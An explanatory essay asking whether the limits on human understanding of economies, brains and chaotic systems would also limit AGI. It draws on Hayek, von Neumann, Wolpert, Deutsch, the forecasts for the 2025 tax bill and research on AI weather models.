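# Do the limits of human understanding of complex systems also limit artificial general intelligence?

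## The question and the two arguments behind it

Specialists have studied economies, societies and brains for generations, but people still understand them poorly. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, would have the same problem. Some think it would, either because the difficulty comes from the systems themselves or because skill in logic is of little use in messy social settings. Others think the difficulty comes from the limits of human minds and that a better reasoner would overcome it.

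A tax law makes the question concrete. In 2025 the United States Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large package of tax cuts and spending changes. Before the final vote several groups of economists estimated its effect on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The White House's own economists, in the Council of Economic Advisers' *The One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), expected the bill to raise GDP by 4.6 to 4.9 percent within four years. For 2034 their figure was 2.4 to 2.7 percent. The Budget Lab at Yale University expected the bill to leave GDP in 2034 slightly *lower*, by 0.1 percent. Eight such estimates stand side by side in the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CEA's Fantastical Economic Assumptions*, and most of the others lie near plus 0.4 percent. (The groups did not all model the same draft. But the Tax Foundation,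 a research group that modelled both the House and the Senate versions, at first found a long-run difference of only 0.4 points between them.)

In *Will the Big Beautiful Bill Lead to an Economic Boom*, William McBride goes through the estimates one at a time to explain why they are so far apart. He is chief economist of the Tax Foundation, which has its own estimate, so he has a stake in the comparison. He finds that the White House figure leaves out several of the bill's tax increases and assumes a large burst of consumer spending. Other differences are harder to call mistakes. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which serves Congress, averaged the results of three models of the economy because they differ in their assumptions about what taxpayers expect Congress to do, how the central bank will respond and how much private investment government borrowing displaces. The average was 0.4 percent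 over ten years, but one of the models gave 0.7. Some differences come from plain errors. In *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Tax Policies*, Watson, Li and colleagues cut the Tax Foundation's own long-run estimate from 1.2 to 0.7 percent after they found a fault in the part of their model that covers housing.

Could a much better reasoner have predicted in 2025 what effects the law would have by 2034? It would presumably have avoided the housing error, but it is less clear whether it could have settled the rest.

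### Complex systems, AGI and superintelligence

A clock is complicated, but each of its many parts does one job, and a person can work out how the whole behaves by studying the parts. A complex system also has many parts, but they interact in ways that make its overall behaviour hard to derive, even for someone who knows each part well.

The classic account of what makes the difference is the mathematician Warren Weaver's *Science and Complexity* (1948), which sorts scientific problems by how many variables they have and how those variables are connected. Problems of simplicity have two, three or four variables, like a single ivory ball rolling on a billiard table. Problems of disorganised complexity have an enormous number of variables, each behaving erratically, but their average behaviour can be calculated. With millions of balls on a huge table, nobody can follow one ball, yet statistical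 methods give the number that strike a stretch of rail each second. Problems of organised complexity involve a sizable number of factors "interrelated into an organic whole". They have too many variables for the methods that work on one ball, and averaging discards the connections that matter. Weaver's examples include the price of wheat, the stabilising of a currency, the behaviour of a labour union and the biochemistry of ageing.

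These problems are hard because of how their parts are organised, not how many parts there are. If the millions of balls are lined up and set rolling in parallel, the statistical methods fail because the motion is no longer random. Economies, societies and brains are organised in Weaver's sense. He thought science could still handle such problems, and he wanted it to learn how within fifty years, by 1998, with help from the new electronic computers and mixed teams of specialists.

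AGI is a weaker idea than superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, though still bound by physical law. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines it more strongly, as a reasoner with as much computing power, memory and cognitive ability as the laws of physics allow. This extreme definition is useful because anything weaker would share that reasoner's limits.

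### Predicting, explaining, controlling, understanding

Talk of "understanding the economy" mixes up four achievements. Prediction is saying correctly what will happen. Explanation is saying why something happened. Control is bringing about a chosen result. Understanding is having a model that one can use both to explain what happened and to work out what would happen if conditions were different. Each can occur without at least one of the others.

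Weaver's life insurer can predict very reliably how many of its customers will die in a year, but it cannot explain why one healthy man and not another will have a fatal accident. Seismologists can explain an earthquake by the strain that had built up along a fault, but they could not have predicted the day it would happen. Astronomers both predicted and explained the return of Halley's comet in 1759, after Alexis Clairaut had worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, but nobody could have changed that path.

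Control can also come before understanding. Ships' surgeons cured scurvy with lemon juice long before anyone knew of vitamin C. Control doesn't always require prediction either, as a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued against Heninger and Johnson under *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. A good pinball player cannot foresee the ball's path for long, but can keep the ball in parts of the table where the next flip will still work. People deal with weather similarly, by building for a wide range of conditions.

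Explanation and understanding are the easiest two to confuse. A financial journalist may correctly attribute yesterday's fall in share prices to a rise in interest rates without knowing how far prices would have fallen if the rise had been half as large. The tax estimates also address what would happen under different conditions, because they compare GDP under the law with GDP if it had never passed. Statisticians will be able to measure only the first of these, in 2034. So a reasoner could forecast 2034 GDP almost perfectly and still not know how the law had affected it.

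In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), Pierre-Simon Laplace described the extreme case of a mind with no such gaps. He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that was vast enough to analyse these data. For it, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". With the laws, the data and the power to compute, this intelligence could predict everything, and it could answer any "what if" by starting the calculation from a different state. Laplace took chance to be a name for missing knowledge. He wrote that the path of one molecule in the air is as regular as the orbit of a planet, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance. He also said that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from this intelligence, though its progress in astronomy was a step in that direction.

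Hardly anyone claims that an AGI would be Laplace's intellect. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker complains that people who fear AI still slide into treating it as one. He objects that a real system has to learn about the messy world of objects and people "one domain at a time", no faster than events happen. The gap between the human economist and Laplace's intellect is wide, and the dispute is about how far across it a physical machine could get.

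### The two arguments

The argument from human limits has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans cannot understand certain complex systems, among them economies, societies and brains.
2. The cause of this failure lies in the systems.
3. A cause that lies in the systems acts on every reasoner alike.
4. Therefore an AGI cannot understand these systems either.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which the record of failure cannot establish alone. Economists would have a long history of bad forecasts whether they merely had too little memory and too short a life to work out the economy, or no reasoner of any ability could do it. The premise therefore also needs support from facts about the systems. Pinker offers one possible reason in *The Best of Times*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He says no theory can predict the world at large, because billions of people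 are spreading ideas through global networks while weather and resources go through chaotic cycles. Pinker is warning against prophecy in general and draws no conclusion about AI. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do draw one, on the ground that mathematics offers no adequate model of such systems.

The other premises can also be challenged. In the first, "cannot" may only mean "have not so far". *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* rejects that premise outright. It argues that if everything is ultimately a mathematical object, humans can comprehend any system, and that they can often use pen and paper when working memory runs out. An argument that nobody can predict an economy ten years ahead also does not show that nobody can understand one. Seismologists understand faults even though they cannot predict the dates of earthquakes. The third premise is open to challenge because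 a system may be hard for everybody and still much harder for some than for others.

The argument from poor transfer starts from the machine:

1. An AGI's strength is logical reasoning, of the sort that proofs, programs and board games reward.
2. Messy social settings reward something else, such as long experience of particular people and places.
3. Strength in logical reasoning does not carry over to that something else.
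4. Therefore an AGI will do poorly in messy social settings.

Pinker argued along these lines in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Aaronson had offered a simple picture of superintelligence as a machine that thinks whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would arrive at special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s, for example, Einstein advised that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell, a founder of modern logic, proposed threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to such a government. A machine that thought as they did, only faster, would give the same advice sooner. Pinker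 sees brilliance as a set of mechanisms, each good for particular things, rather than a general quantity that a machine could simply have more of.

The examples support a modest version of the third premise. Einstein was much less impressive on politics than on physics, but that does not make him worse at politics than the average person or the average statesman of 1950. The conclusion has the same ambiguity. "Poorly" could mean worse than the machine does at mathematics or worse than people do in the same setting, and only the second meaning would give humans an advantage.

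The first premise, however, fits poorly with the definition of AGI, which covers the full range of human cognitive work. That range includes negotiating, managing a team and noticing that a client is about to walk out. A system that can prove theorems but cannot do these things is not yet an AGI. Aaronson's own picture also went beyond physics, since he included sped-up copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself. A defender of the argument can reply that the systems laboratories build will be uneven in ability whatever the definition requires. The premise then becomes an empirically testable claim about how engineers train machines.

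The two arguments often appear together, but they are not very compatible. If messy settings reward experience and judgement, then some reasoners do better in them than others, and skill matters there. According to the strong form of the argument from human limits, however, everyone fails for the same reason.

### Limits of the reasoner and limits of the system

Both disputes depend on whether a given limit is agent-relative or universal. An agent-relative limit comes from the reasoner's memory, speed, lifespan or concepts, so it can differ between reasoners. A universal limit comes from the system, the available data or mathematics, and it applies to every physical reasoner.

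A billiard table can show both kinds of limit. Weaver remarked that the motion of ten or fifteen balls on a table defeats analysis because the labour is too great, although the theory is not difficult. That limit was agent-relative, since an ordinary computer can now do the work in moments. But the same computer cannot predict the balls' paths for long, because tiny errors in their measured starting positions grow with every collision (physicists call this chaos), and no reasoner gets perfect measurements. Laplace thought all limits on knowledge were agent-relative. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, does not go that far, but he gives reasons to expect that many human limits are. The width of the birth canal and a tight energy budget limited the size of the human brain, and nothing in the ancestral environment selected for skill at algebraic number theory.

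Humans may be far from a limit even if it applies to every intelligence. Heninger and Johnson say a task has a "low ceiling" if it is so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it very well, and "ample headroom" if a superintelligence could far outdo people. Another commenter under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that omniscience and headroom are separate questions. A machine that did the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each at a hundred times human speed, would be far above us but still not know everything.

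Many limits lie in between, and moving them takes large increases in data or computing power. Heninger and Johnson explain why this is so for chaos. The error grows exponentially with time, so the length of a useful forecast grows only logarithmically with the precision of the initial measurements. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measurements ten times as precise then add between six and seven days of useful forecast, and measurements a hundred times as precise add about thirteen. Each further week requires measurements roughly ten times as precise again. A reasoner with more resources or greater ability can therefore predict further ahead, but not in proportion to the resources it uses.

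The tax estimates are limited in several ways. The error in the housing figures was a human mistake. A big enough survey in 2025 might have established what taxpayers then expected Congress to do, but it would have cost money. How the central bank will respond in 2031 depends on decisions its officials have not yet made.

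## Limits that belong to the human mind

Memory and reading speed limit human understanding. Adults can keep only about four unrelated items in mind at once, and someone who read for eight hours every day, at 250 words a minute, would get through roughly two billion words in fifty years. An AGI would not have to share these limits, since engineers can add memory to a machine and run it faster. But some philosophers suspect that there are also ideas human minds can never acquire. The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), set out to prove that no mind can fully explain another mind as complex as itself.

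### Problems and mysteries

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that thing. His main example, in the 1989 paper "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?", is how brains produce consciousness. People who look inward find experiences but no neurons, and people who look at a brain find only tissue arranged in space. McGinn thinks that some ordinary natural property of brains connects the tissue to the experiences, but that neither way of looking could ever give people the concept of it. A different kind of mind might grasp it easily, just as monkeys grasp things that rats cannot.

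The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve by scientific methods, from mysteries, which they cannot. A mouse can learn many mazes but would never learn one that required a turn at every prime number. Chomsky thinks a mind without such limits would have no abilities either, because the inborn structure that makes some things easy to learn also puts others out of reach. A creature with a different structure might find some human mysteries trivial.

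Pinker made the same guess about consciousness in *Time* magazine in 2007. Human brains can't hold a hundred numbers in memory or visualise seven-dimensional space, he wrote, so perhaps they can't grasp why information processing should feel like anything from the inside. He called this a bet and said that a future Darwin or Einstein might prove him wrong. His two comparisons are weaker than they look, because people can write the hundred numbers down, and mathematicians use algebra to work in seven dimensions even though they can't picture them. Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected to McGinn's comparison with animals. A monkey can't understand the questions of physics, let alone the answers, he argued, whereas people understand McGinn's questions well enough to argue about them.

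It is also hard to tell a mystery from a problem that nobody has solved yet. McGinn's list of mysteries includes consciousness, the self, meaning, knowledge and free will, but not economies. Economists who disagreed about the 2025 tax law all had the concepts of a price, a deficit and an expectation, but disagreed about which assumptions to make. Cognitive closure may therefore explain why people do not understand consciousness, but nobody has shown that it explains why they forecast GDP badly.

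Where closure does exist, it is agent-relative by definition, so it gives no reason to expect the same gaps in a mind with other ways of forming concepts. (A machine that learns mostly from human writing might start with human concepts and inherit some of the gaps. Whether it could then get beyond them is an open question.)

### Hayek's argument about explanation

Hayek begins by setting aside a less interesting sort of limit. Physicists may know exactly how waves form on water and still never predict the shape of one particular wave on the ocean, because there are too many variables to measure or to handle. Hayek called such limits practical and hoped that people would keep pushing them back. The limit he wanted to establish was absolute, and it came from what explaining is:

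1. To explain something is to build a model of it. A model sorts the elements of a situation into classes and derives what elements of those classes will do together.
2. The complexity of an object is the number of different headings under which the explaining device classifies it.
3. A device that can tell apart any two objects that differ under even one heading needs many more responses than an object has headings. With ten yes-or-no properties there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the device needs a response for each.
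4. A classifying device must therefore be more complex than the objects it classifies. A device that builds models must be more complex still, because it has to represent how each element would behave in many situations besides the actual one.
5. The brain is such a device, so it can never fully explain itself or anything else of its own complexity.

Hayek illustrates the fourth step with two machines. One sorts objects by length, so it must be able to respond to many lengths, though each object has only one. The other is a calculator that can display numbers only up to 999,999,999. It cannot display the number of different sums it can do, since 500 million pairs of numbers add up to 999,999,999 alone.

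He also argues that a mind which explained itself would have to act on a piece of knowledge and, at the same moment, know what had caused it to hold that knowledge. He considers this a contradiction in terms. People could not avoid the limit by explaining one thought at a time, because in his theory a thought is defined only by its relations to all the others in the same mind.

An explanation of the principle, as Hayek calls it, is still possible. Most people can explain in this sense how clockwork turns a pair of hands at a constant speed, but can't say where the hands of a particular clock will be at a particular moment. In *The theory of complex phenomena* (1964), he extended the idea from minds to living things and societies. He argued that a theory of a complex system can predict patterns, the general kinds of outcome that the system will or won't produce, but not particular events.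 Darwin's theory of evolution, for example, explains how species come to fit their surroundings but can't be used to predict which species will exist in a million years. By the same standard, an economist might predict that a tax cut on new machinery will lead firms to buy more of it, but would not predict the exact level of GDP in 2034.

A theory that predicts only patterns is harder to refute. The philosopher Karl Popper wanted scientists to prefer theories that a few observations could refute. He therefore ranked the claim that a planet moves in a circle above the claim that it moves in an ellipse, even before either was tested. Hayek was willing to accept theories that were somewhat harder to refute if they offered insight. Mihnea Moldoveanu, who introduced a reprint of Hayek's essay, thinks chaos theory later supported Hayek, because it predicts when a system will start to behave chaotically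 but not where the system will be at a given time. But he adds that researchers can turn such a pattern into an exact number, such as the boundary at which orderly behaviour ends, and test that number as strictly as Popper wished. Whether a prediction counts as a pattern or a particular therefore depends partly on which quantities a theorist chooses to describe.

Hayek's reason for thinking that people can predict only patterns also matters. Fiori (2009), in *Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge*, finds that Hayek defined complexity sometimes by the number of variables and sometimes by how they are connected, usually relying on the first. Hayek said that simple and complex phenomena differ only in degree. Fiori objects that the number of parts in a living system says little about how it works, and that even very elementary structures can have a great many variables. The objection seems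 right, and it is similar to Weaver's point about the billiard balls. But if Hayek's measure is correct, people can predict a system in detail only when it has few enough variables for them to handle, and a reasoner that could handle more variables could predict more complex systems in detail.

But more capacity would not help equally with every problem. Scott Scheall, in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, distinguishes two problems that Hayek's method implies. Scientists may lack the data to fill in a good model, or their model may leave out so much that even complete data would not yield a full explanation. A better reasoner could improve the model but could not obtain missing data by thinking harder. Hayek believed that much of the data about an economy is scattered among millions of people as knowledge of their own circumstances.

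### Does a model have to match its object?

The weakest part of Hayek's proof is the claim that a device must be more complex than what it classifies. He measures the two on different scales, counting properties for the object but *combinations* of properties for the device. A scanner could have ten sensors, one for each yes-or-no property, and ten lamps that show the readings. It would have 1,024 different responses, as Hayek requires, but only one sensor and one lamp for each property, so it would not be a hundred times as complex as the objects it scans.

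The calculator example has a similar weakness. A calculator with a nine-digit display can add about 250 quadrillion pairs of different numbers, and that count has eighteen digits, too many for the display. But someone can still compute the count on the same calculator by working in parts and writing the intermediate results on paper.

Four years before Hayek's book, the mathematician John von Neumann examined a similar intuition in a lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. If one machine builds another, it seems that the builder must contain a full description of the product as well as the equipment to act on that description, so the product must always be simpler. Von Neumann granted that this sounds plausible, but pointed out that organisms have offspring as complex as themselves and that evolution has, over long periods, produced more complex organisms from simpler ones.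 He then outlined a machine that could build an exact copy of itself out of about a dozen kinds of parts floating around it. The machine carries a description of its own design and uses it twice, first as instructions for building the copy and then as a text to duplicate and pass on. It therefore doesn't need an endless series of descriptions of descriptions. Hayek had used this kind of regress to support his conclusion, arguing that a complete picture of the world would have to include a picture of the picture.

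Alan Turing's result about computing machines, which von Neumann also described, bears even more directly on Hayek's premise. Turing proved that a single "universal" machine can imitate every other computing machine, including one twice its size and complexity. The universal machine needs only a description of the other machine on a paper tape, which it reads and follows step by step. Von Neumann found this no more mysterious than the ability to use a dictionary and a grammar.

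A defender of Hayek could count the tape as part of the machine. Hayek's claim would then be that a complete model needs at least as much storage as the shortest complete description of its object. That is true, but paper or disks can provide storage that a brain lacks. The storage requirement also does not settle how long the imitation would take.

Most useful models are far from complete. In 1931 Harry Beck drew a map of the London Underground that ignored distances and most of the city's geography, and passengers found their way better with it than with accurate maps. Researchers who simulate organisations call the problem of too much detail Bonini's paradox, after the Stanford business professor Charles Bonini. John Dutton and William Starbuck wrote in 1971 that as a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as hard to understand as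 the system. The biologist Richard Levins had complained in 1966 that a sufficiently detailed model of an ecosystem would have too many parameters to measure and equations too hard to solve, and that even its solutions "would have no meaning for us". Whether the solutions have meaning depends on the reader, and a mind with a larger working memory could add more detail before its model became useless to it.

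Hayek would have accepted the Underground map as an explanation of the principle, because his proof concerns only full explanation in detail. Economists don't need to explain an economy that fully. They can estimate what a tax law does to GDP without predicting what each taxpayer will buy. So even if the proof worked, it would not show that people cannot understand economies, because understanding an economy takes much less than explaining it in full.

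Von Neumann suspected that some systems cannot be simplified by leaving out details. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a network of very simple artificial neurons can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. Von Neumann asked whether every behaviour has such a description of manageable length. A description of how to recognise a triangle might start with straight-sided ones, but it must also cover triangles with curved sides, with gaps in the outline, or suggested only by a patch of shading, and it grows longer and vaguer as these are added. Recognising triangles is in turn a tiny part of the general ability to see that one shape is like another. Von Neumann thought that the wiring of the visual brain might itself be the simplest description of that ability.

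Walter Weimer's *Complex Phenomena and the Superior Power of Negative Rules of Order* (2020) turns this suspicion into a definition, under which a system has essential complexity when its most concise rigorous model is at least as complex as the system. Weimer concludes, like Hayek, that people can know only the principles by which such a system works. Von Neumann was more cautious. He called the idea "perfectly possible" but offered no proof, and he still believed that the nervous system required a new logical theory. The conjecture also doesn't establish which systems have essential complexity. The visual brain may have it, while an economy, or at least the behaviour of its main averages, may not.

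If von Neumann's conjecture is true of some system, that system has no compact theory, so no reasoner can find one, whatever its ability. But a reasoner with enough memory could still store and use a long description of the system, perhaps as a model with billions of parameters fitted to data. Whether a reasoner can work with such a system therefore depends on how much it can store.

### Where the higher ceiling ends

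Even if these objections fail, Hayek's own account allows that a brain built on the same principles as ours but more complex might explain what happens in ours, although it could not fully explain its own operations. He also thought it possible that people who knew only the principle on which the brain works could build a machine that reproduced the brain's action and predicted what the brain would do. He saw no contradiction in this, and compared the machine to a calculator that solves problems its makers have never solved.

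Hayek's argument therefore does not show that AGI would share the limits of human understanding. His proof depends on how complex the explainer is relative to what it explains. An AGI more complex than the human mind could explain more of human affairs, but it would face the same limit when it tried to explain itself or similar AI systems.

The physicist David Wolpert proves a stricter result of this kind in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). He calls anything that observes, predicts, remembers or controls something in the world an "inference device". A device has a set-up, which includes a question, and a yes-or-no answer. It infers a quantity if, for each possible value, there is a set-up under which the device answers yes exactly when the quantity has that value, in every history that the laws of physics allow. Wolpert proves that two devices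 cannot each infer the other if neither device's set-up restricts the other's.

The proof is a version of the liar paradox. Suppose Ada must predict, yes or no, whether Ben will answer yes, and Ben must predict whether Ada will answer no. If Ada answers yes, she is right only if Ben also answers yes, but then Ben has wrongly predicted that she would answer no. If Ada answers no, she is right only if Ben answers no, but then Ben has wrongly predicted that she would not answer no. One of them must be wrong, however clever they are. Even a single forecaster cannot correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer be no?"

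The theorem is a universal limit because it follows from the definition of a device alone. Wolpert says it would hold even in a finite universe without chaos, and for agents that could compute things no ordinary computer can. He had already drawn out some consequences in *Physical limits of inference* (2007), including that at most one device with a free choice of set-up can predict all the others with guaranteed accuracy, and that no two devices can flawlessly emulate each other.

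Hayek's limit applies to equals. Wolpert's applies to any two devices, however unequal, but it only rules out each inferring the other. Neither limit stops a machine from predicting people who cannot predict it. Wolpert's theorem also concerns a guarantee of being right on every question, including questions chosen to cause trouble, so it does not show that Ada and Ben would be bad at forecasting next year's inflation.

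Both limits would matter more as AI systems spread. Even if an AGI could predict the present economy much better than people can, once many firms used such systems it would be dealing with an economy that included systems as capable as itself.

### Humans as universal explainers

Some writers deny that human understanding has any such limit. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers". He compares them to universal computers, each of which can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. In his view, once humans could create explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses, they could understand anything that anyone can understand. A truth about the world that only a superior mind could ever understand would be as inexplicable to people as a miracle, so Deutsch regards belief in such truths as a form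 of belief in the supernatural.

Thane Ruthenis reaches a similar position in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, starting from the working-memory problem. People reduce the load by grouping many things into one. A long series of chess moves becomes a strategy, and a mass of traders becomes a market. The new object follows different rules from its parts, and people learn those rules too. Ruthenis thinks any mind must work like this, because it has to act in a world much bigger than itself. Such grouping is possible, in Ruthenis's view, because the world is full of regularities that can be stated briefly.

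Ruthenis and von Neumann disagree about this last claim. If some systems are their own simplest descriptions, they contain no brief regularities to find, and grouping stops helping. The analogy with computers also has a gap. Deutsch and Ruthenis need a universal ability to *understand*, which Turing's theorem doesn't provide. Universality in Turing's sense requires only that a clerk with enough paper can carry out every step of any program by hand, and the clerk can do that without understanding what the program does. The best evidence for Deutsch and Ruthenis is the progress people have already made in fields that were of no use to their ancestors, from quantum mechanics to molecular biology. Chomsky could answer that a list of successful sciences will contain only the problems that suited human minds.

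If Deutsch and Ruthenis are right, the first premise of the argument from human limits is false. But their view also implies that AGI understanding would not differ in kind from human understanding. An AGI could have no ideas that people couldn't understand, and would differ from them only in speed, memory and skill.

Differences between equally general minds may still be very large. Ruthenis thinks a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, but he accepts that minds that have it can differ in computing power, working memory, how often they reason instead of following habit, and how well they direct their reasoning. He also thinks an AGI only slightly above human level could endanger everyone. Deutsch, by contrast, expects people to make up differences in speed and memory by using computers themselves.

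### What "in principle" is worth

The longer an explanation is, the less comfort people can take from universality. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. This can be done for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but their program showed that it becomes impossible when 7,825 is included. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. If it were English text, one person would need about 15,000 lifetimes of reading to finish it.

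Another program has checked the proof, so mathematicians have good reason to accept the result, and they could read any page of it. But the only known reason the colouring fails at 7,825 is an enormous list of cases, and nobody knows whether a shorter one exists. Deutsch could say that a list of cases is not an explanation, and that people can find a real one if it exists. If none exists, a faster machine could read the whole list and still might not understand why the colouring fails.

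If a model of an economy took one person a thousand lifetimes to read, or fifty thousand years, the economy it described would vanish long before the reader finished. A thousand people could divide the model and finish in one lifetime, but each would know only a thousandth of it, and questions about an economy tend to depend on how distant parts affect each other. A machine that started in 2025 and read ten thousand times as fast as a person would finish in 2030, too late to inform the vote on the tax law but in time to help predict conditions in 2034.

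## Limits that bind any reasoner: chaos and computation

Extra speed and memory help a great deal when a model is long, but much less when small errors in the data or the number of steps in a calculation grow very quickly. Mathematicians and physicists have proved results about both problems, and writers on AI often cite them as limits on any intelligence.

### How errors set a prediction horizon

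A system has sensitive dependence on initial conditions if two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes. Simple arithmetic can produce it. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole-number part, and repeat. Starting from 0.2, the sequence runs 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then repeats. Starting from 0.2001, it looks much the same at first, but the gap between the two sequences doubles at every step, and after twelve steps the first is at 0.2 and the second at 0.6096. The rule contains no randomness, but someone who measured the starting number to three decimal places could not have told the two apart.

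Chaotic systems in nature behave similarly on average, as long as the error is still small. If the initial error is δ and it grows at a rate λ, the error after a time *t* is δ multiplied by e^(λ*t*). The forecast stops being useful when this reaches the tolerance Δ, the largest error its user can accept. Setting the two equal and solving for time gives the prediction horizon:

*t* = ln(Δ / δ) / λ

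If errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, λ is about 0.46 per day. When the largest tolerable error is a hundred times the initial error, the forecast horizon is about 10 days. Measurements a million times more accurate would extend it only to about 40 days for the same tolerable error.

The formula sets no maximum, because a forecaster who keeps improving the measurements can always predict a little further ahead. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that the atmosphere may have one. He suggested that some fluids obey deterministic laws, yet no observer could distinguish them from fluids that don't. Air moves on many scales at once, and errors grow faster on the small ones. According to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), errors double in about five days in simulations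 of the large-scale circulation, but in a few minutes for a structure the size of a thunderstorm. Better measurements confine the initial error to smaller scales, where it grows faster.

*Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* calculates the limit on weather forecasting by adding up the times an error takes to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large, and so on up to whole weather systems. Each step takes about 63 percent as long as the one after it. If the last step takes five days, to use an illustrative figure, the earlier ones take 3.1 days, 2 days, 1.25 days and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 13.5 days. A forecaster who observed eddies a thousand times smaller than the weather system would already be within about three hours of that limit, and no further improvement could get past it. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical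 chaotic systems* (2019) states that, in general, such a limit requires the growth rate to rise fast enough as the error shrinks.

Nobody has proved that real air meets this condition, and *The real butterfly effect* (2014) calls it an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, do. The evidence for it comes from simulations and records of operational forecasts, and it covers disturbances that are small compared with a weather system but large enough to escape the smoothing effect of viscosity. Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, a letter from 2024, concludes that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because viscosity damps such a small disturbance. The effect also occurs only in some states of the atmosphere. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors already present at large scales may often spoil regional forecasts before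 errors from the smallest scales have spread upward.

### What AI weather models show

AI weather models give researchers a new way to test these ideas. Most contain no equations of physics. They learn from about forty years of records how the atmosphere changes over a period of hours, and they make longer forecasts by feeding each output back in. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models have outperformed the best physics-based ones on forecasts of up to ten days, while running ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as fast.

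Meteorologists had good reasons to doubt that a model could learn to forecast from past weather records. One estimate put the amount of data needed at 10^30 years. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this estimate assumed a forecaster who searches the records for a day that closely resembles today. Neural networks instead fit a smooth rule to all the days together, and can apply what happened in one region to another, so the estimate mostly reflected a limit of the search method rather than a universal limit on learning from data.

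The networks, however, don't reproduce how quickly tiny errors grow in a chaotic atmosphere. Selz and Craig (2023) ran Pangu-Weather, one of the first successful AI models, from five starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement uncertainty. In a physics-based model called ICON, the differences grew rapidly within hours. In Pangu they grew slowly, at nearly the same rate as large differences do, and after three days their energy was 100,000 times too small. If Pangu were right, good enough instruments would make weather predictable without limit.

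Three years later Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six AI models, varying the starting uncertainty in ten steps. ICON's forecast horizon lengthened steadily until the uncertainty was down to about a tenth of its present value, then gained less and levelled off at 12 to 13 days. No AI model reproduced this in a physically consistent way. A few seemed to level off too, but only because of numerical noise, which disappeared in two of them when they were run on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. Chen and colleagues found that four newer models, built to produce a range of possible forecasts, also do poorly at simulating the fast early growth of small-scale differences.

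Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the accuracy and the missing butterfly effect to coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few averages instead of all its parts. Their clearest test uses a toy atmosphere with 8 slow, large variables and 256 fast, small ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long time intervals, predicted those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design trained on all the variables, at short intervals, showed explosive error growth like the real system's, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The official versions of Pangu follow the same pattern. The version that uses 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the version that uses hourly steps does so for only 2 days when run alone.

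So a less detailed model can be the better forecaster. A network that has never seen the small scales still learns their average effect on the large ones, without inheriting their errors. (Coarse-graining also let the team train networks that run the weather backwards, with useful accuracy for 6.5 days into the past. Physics-based models blow up almost at once when anyone tries this.)

Researchers disagree about whether the missing butterfly effect is a fault. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) think the two-week limit may be too short for large weather systems. They repeatedly adjusted the starting state of GraphCast, another AI model, until its forecast followed the weather that actually occurred. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the ten-day forecast error by 86 percent on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, useful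 skill lasted 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days. Because these forecasts matched the real atmosphere, not just another GraphCast run, Vonich and Hakim argue that the real atmosphere must be at least that predictable at large scales.

The adjustments used several weeks of later weather data, which no forecaster has. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting states exist. Longer forecasts also needed ever finer adjustments, so with 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, the method gained little beyond 14 days. It reached a month only with 64-bit numbers, and no weather station measures temperature to even seven digits.

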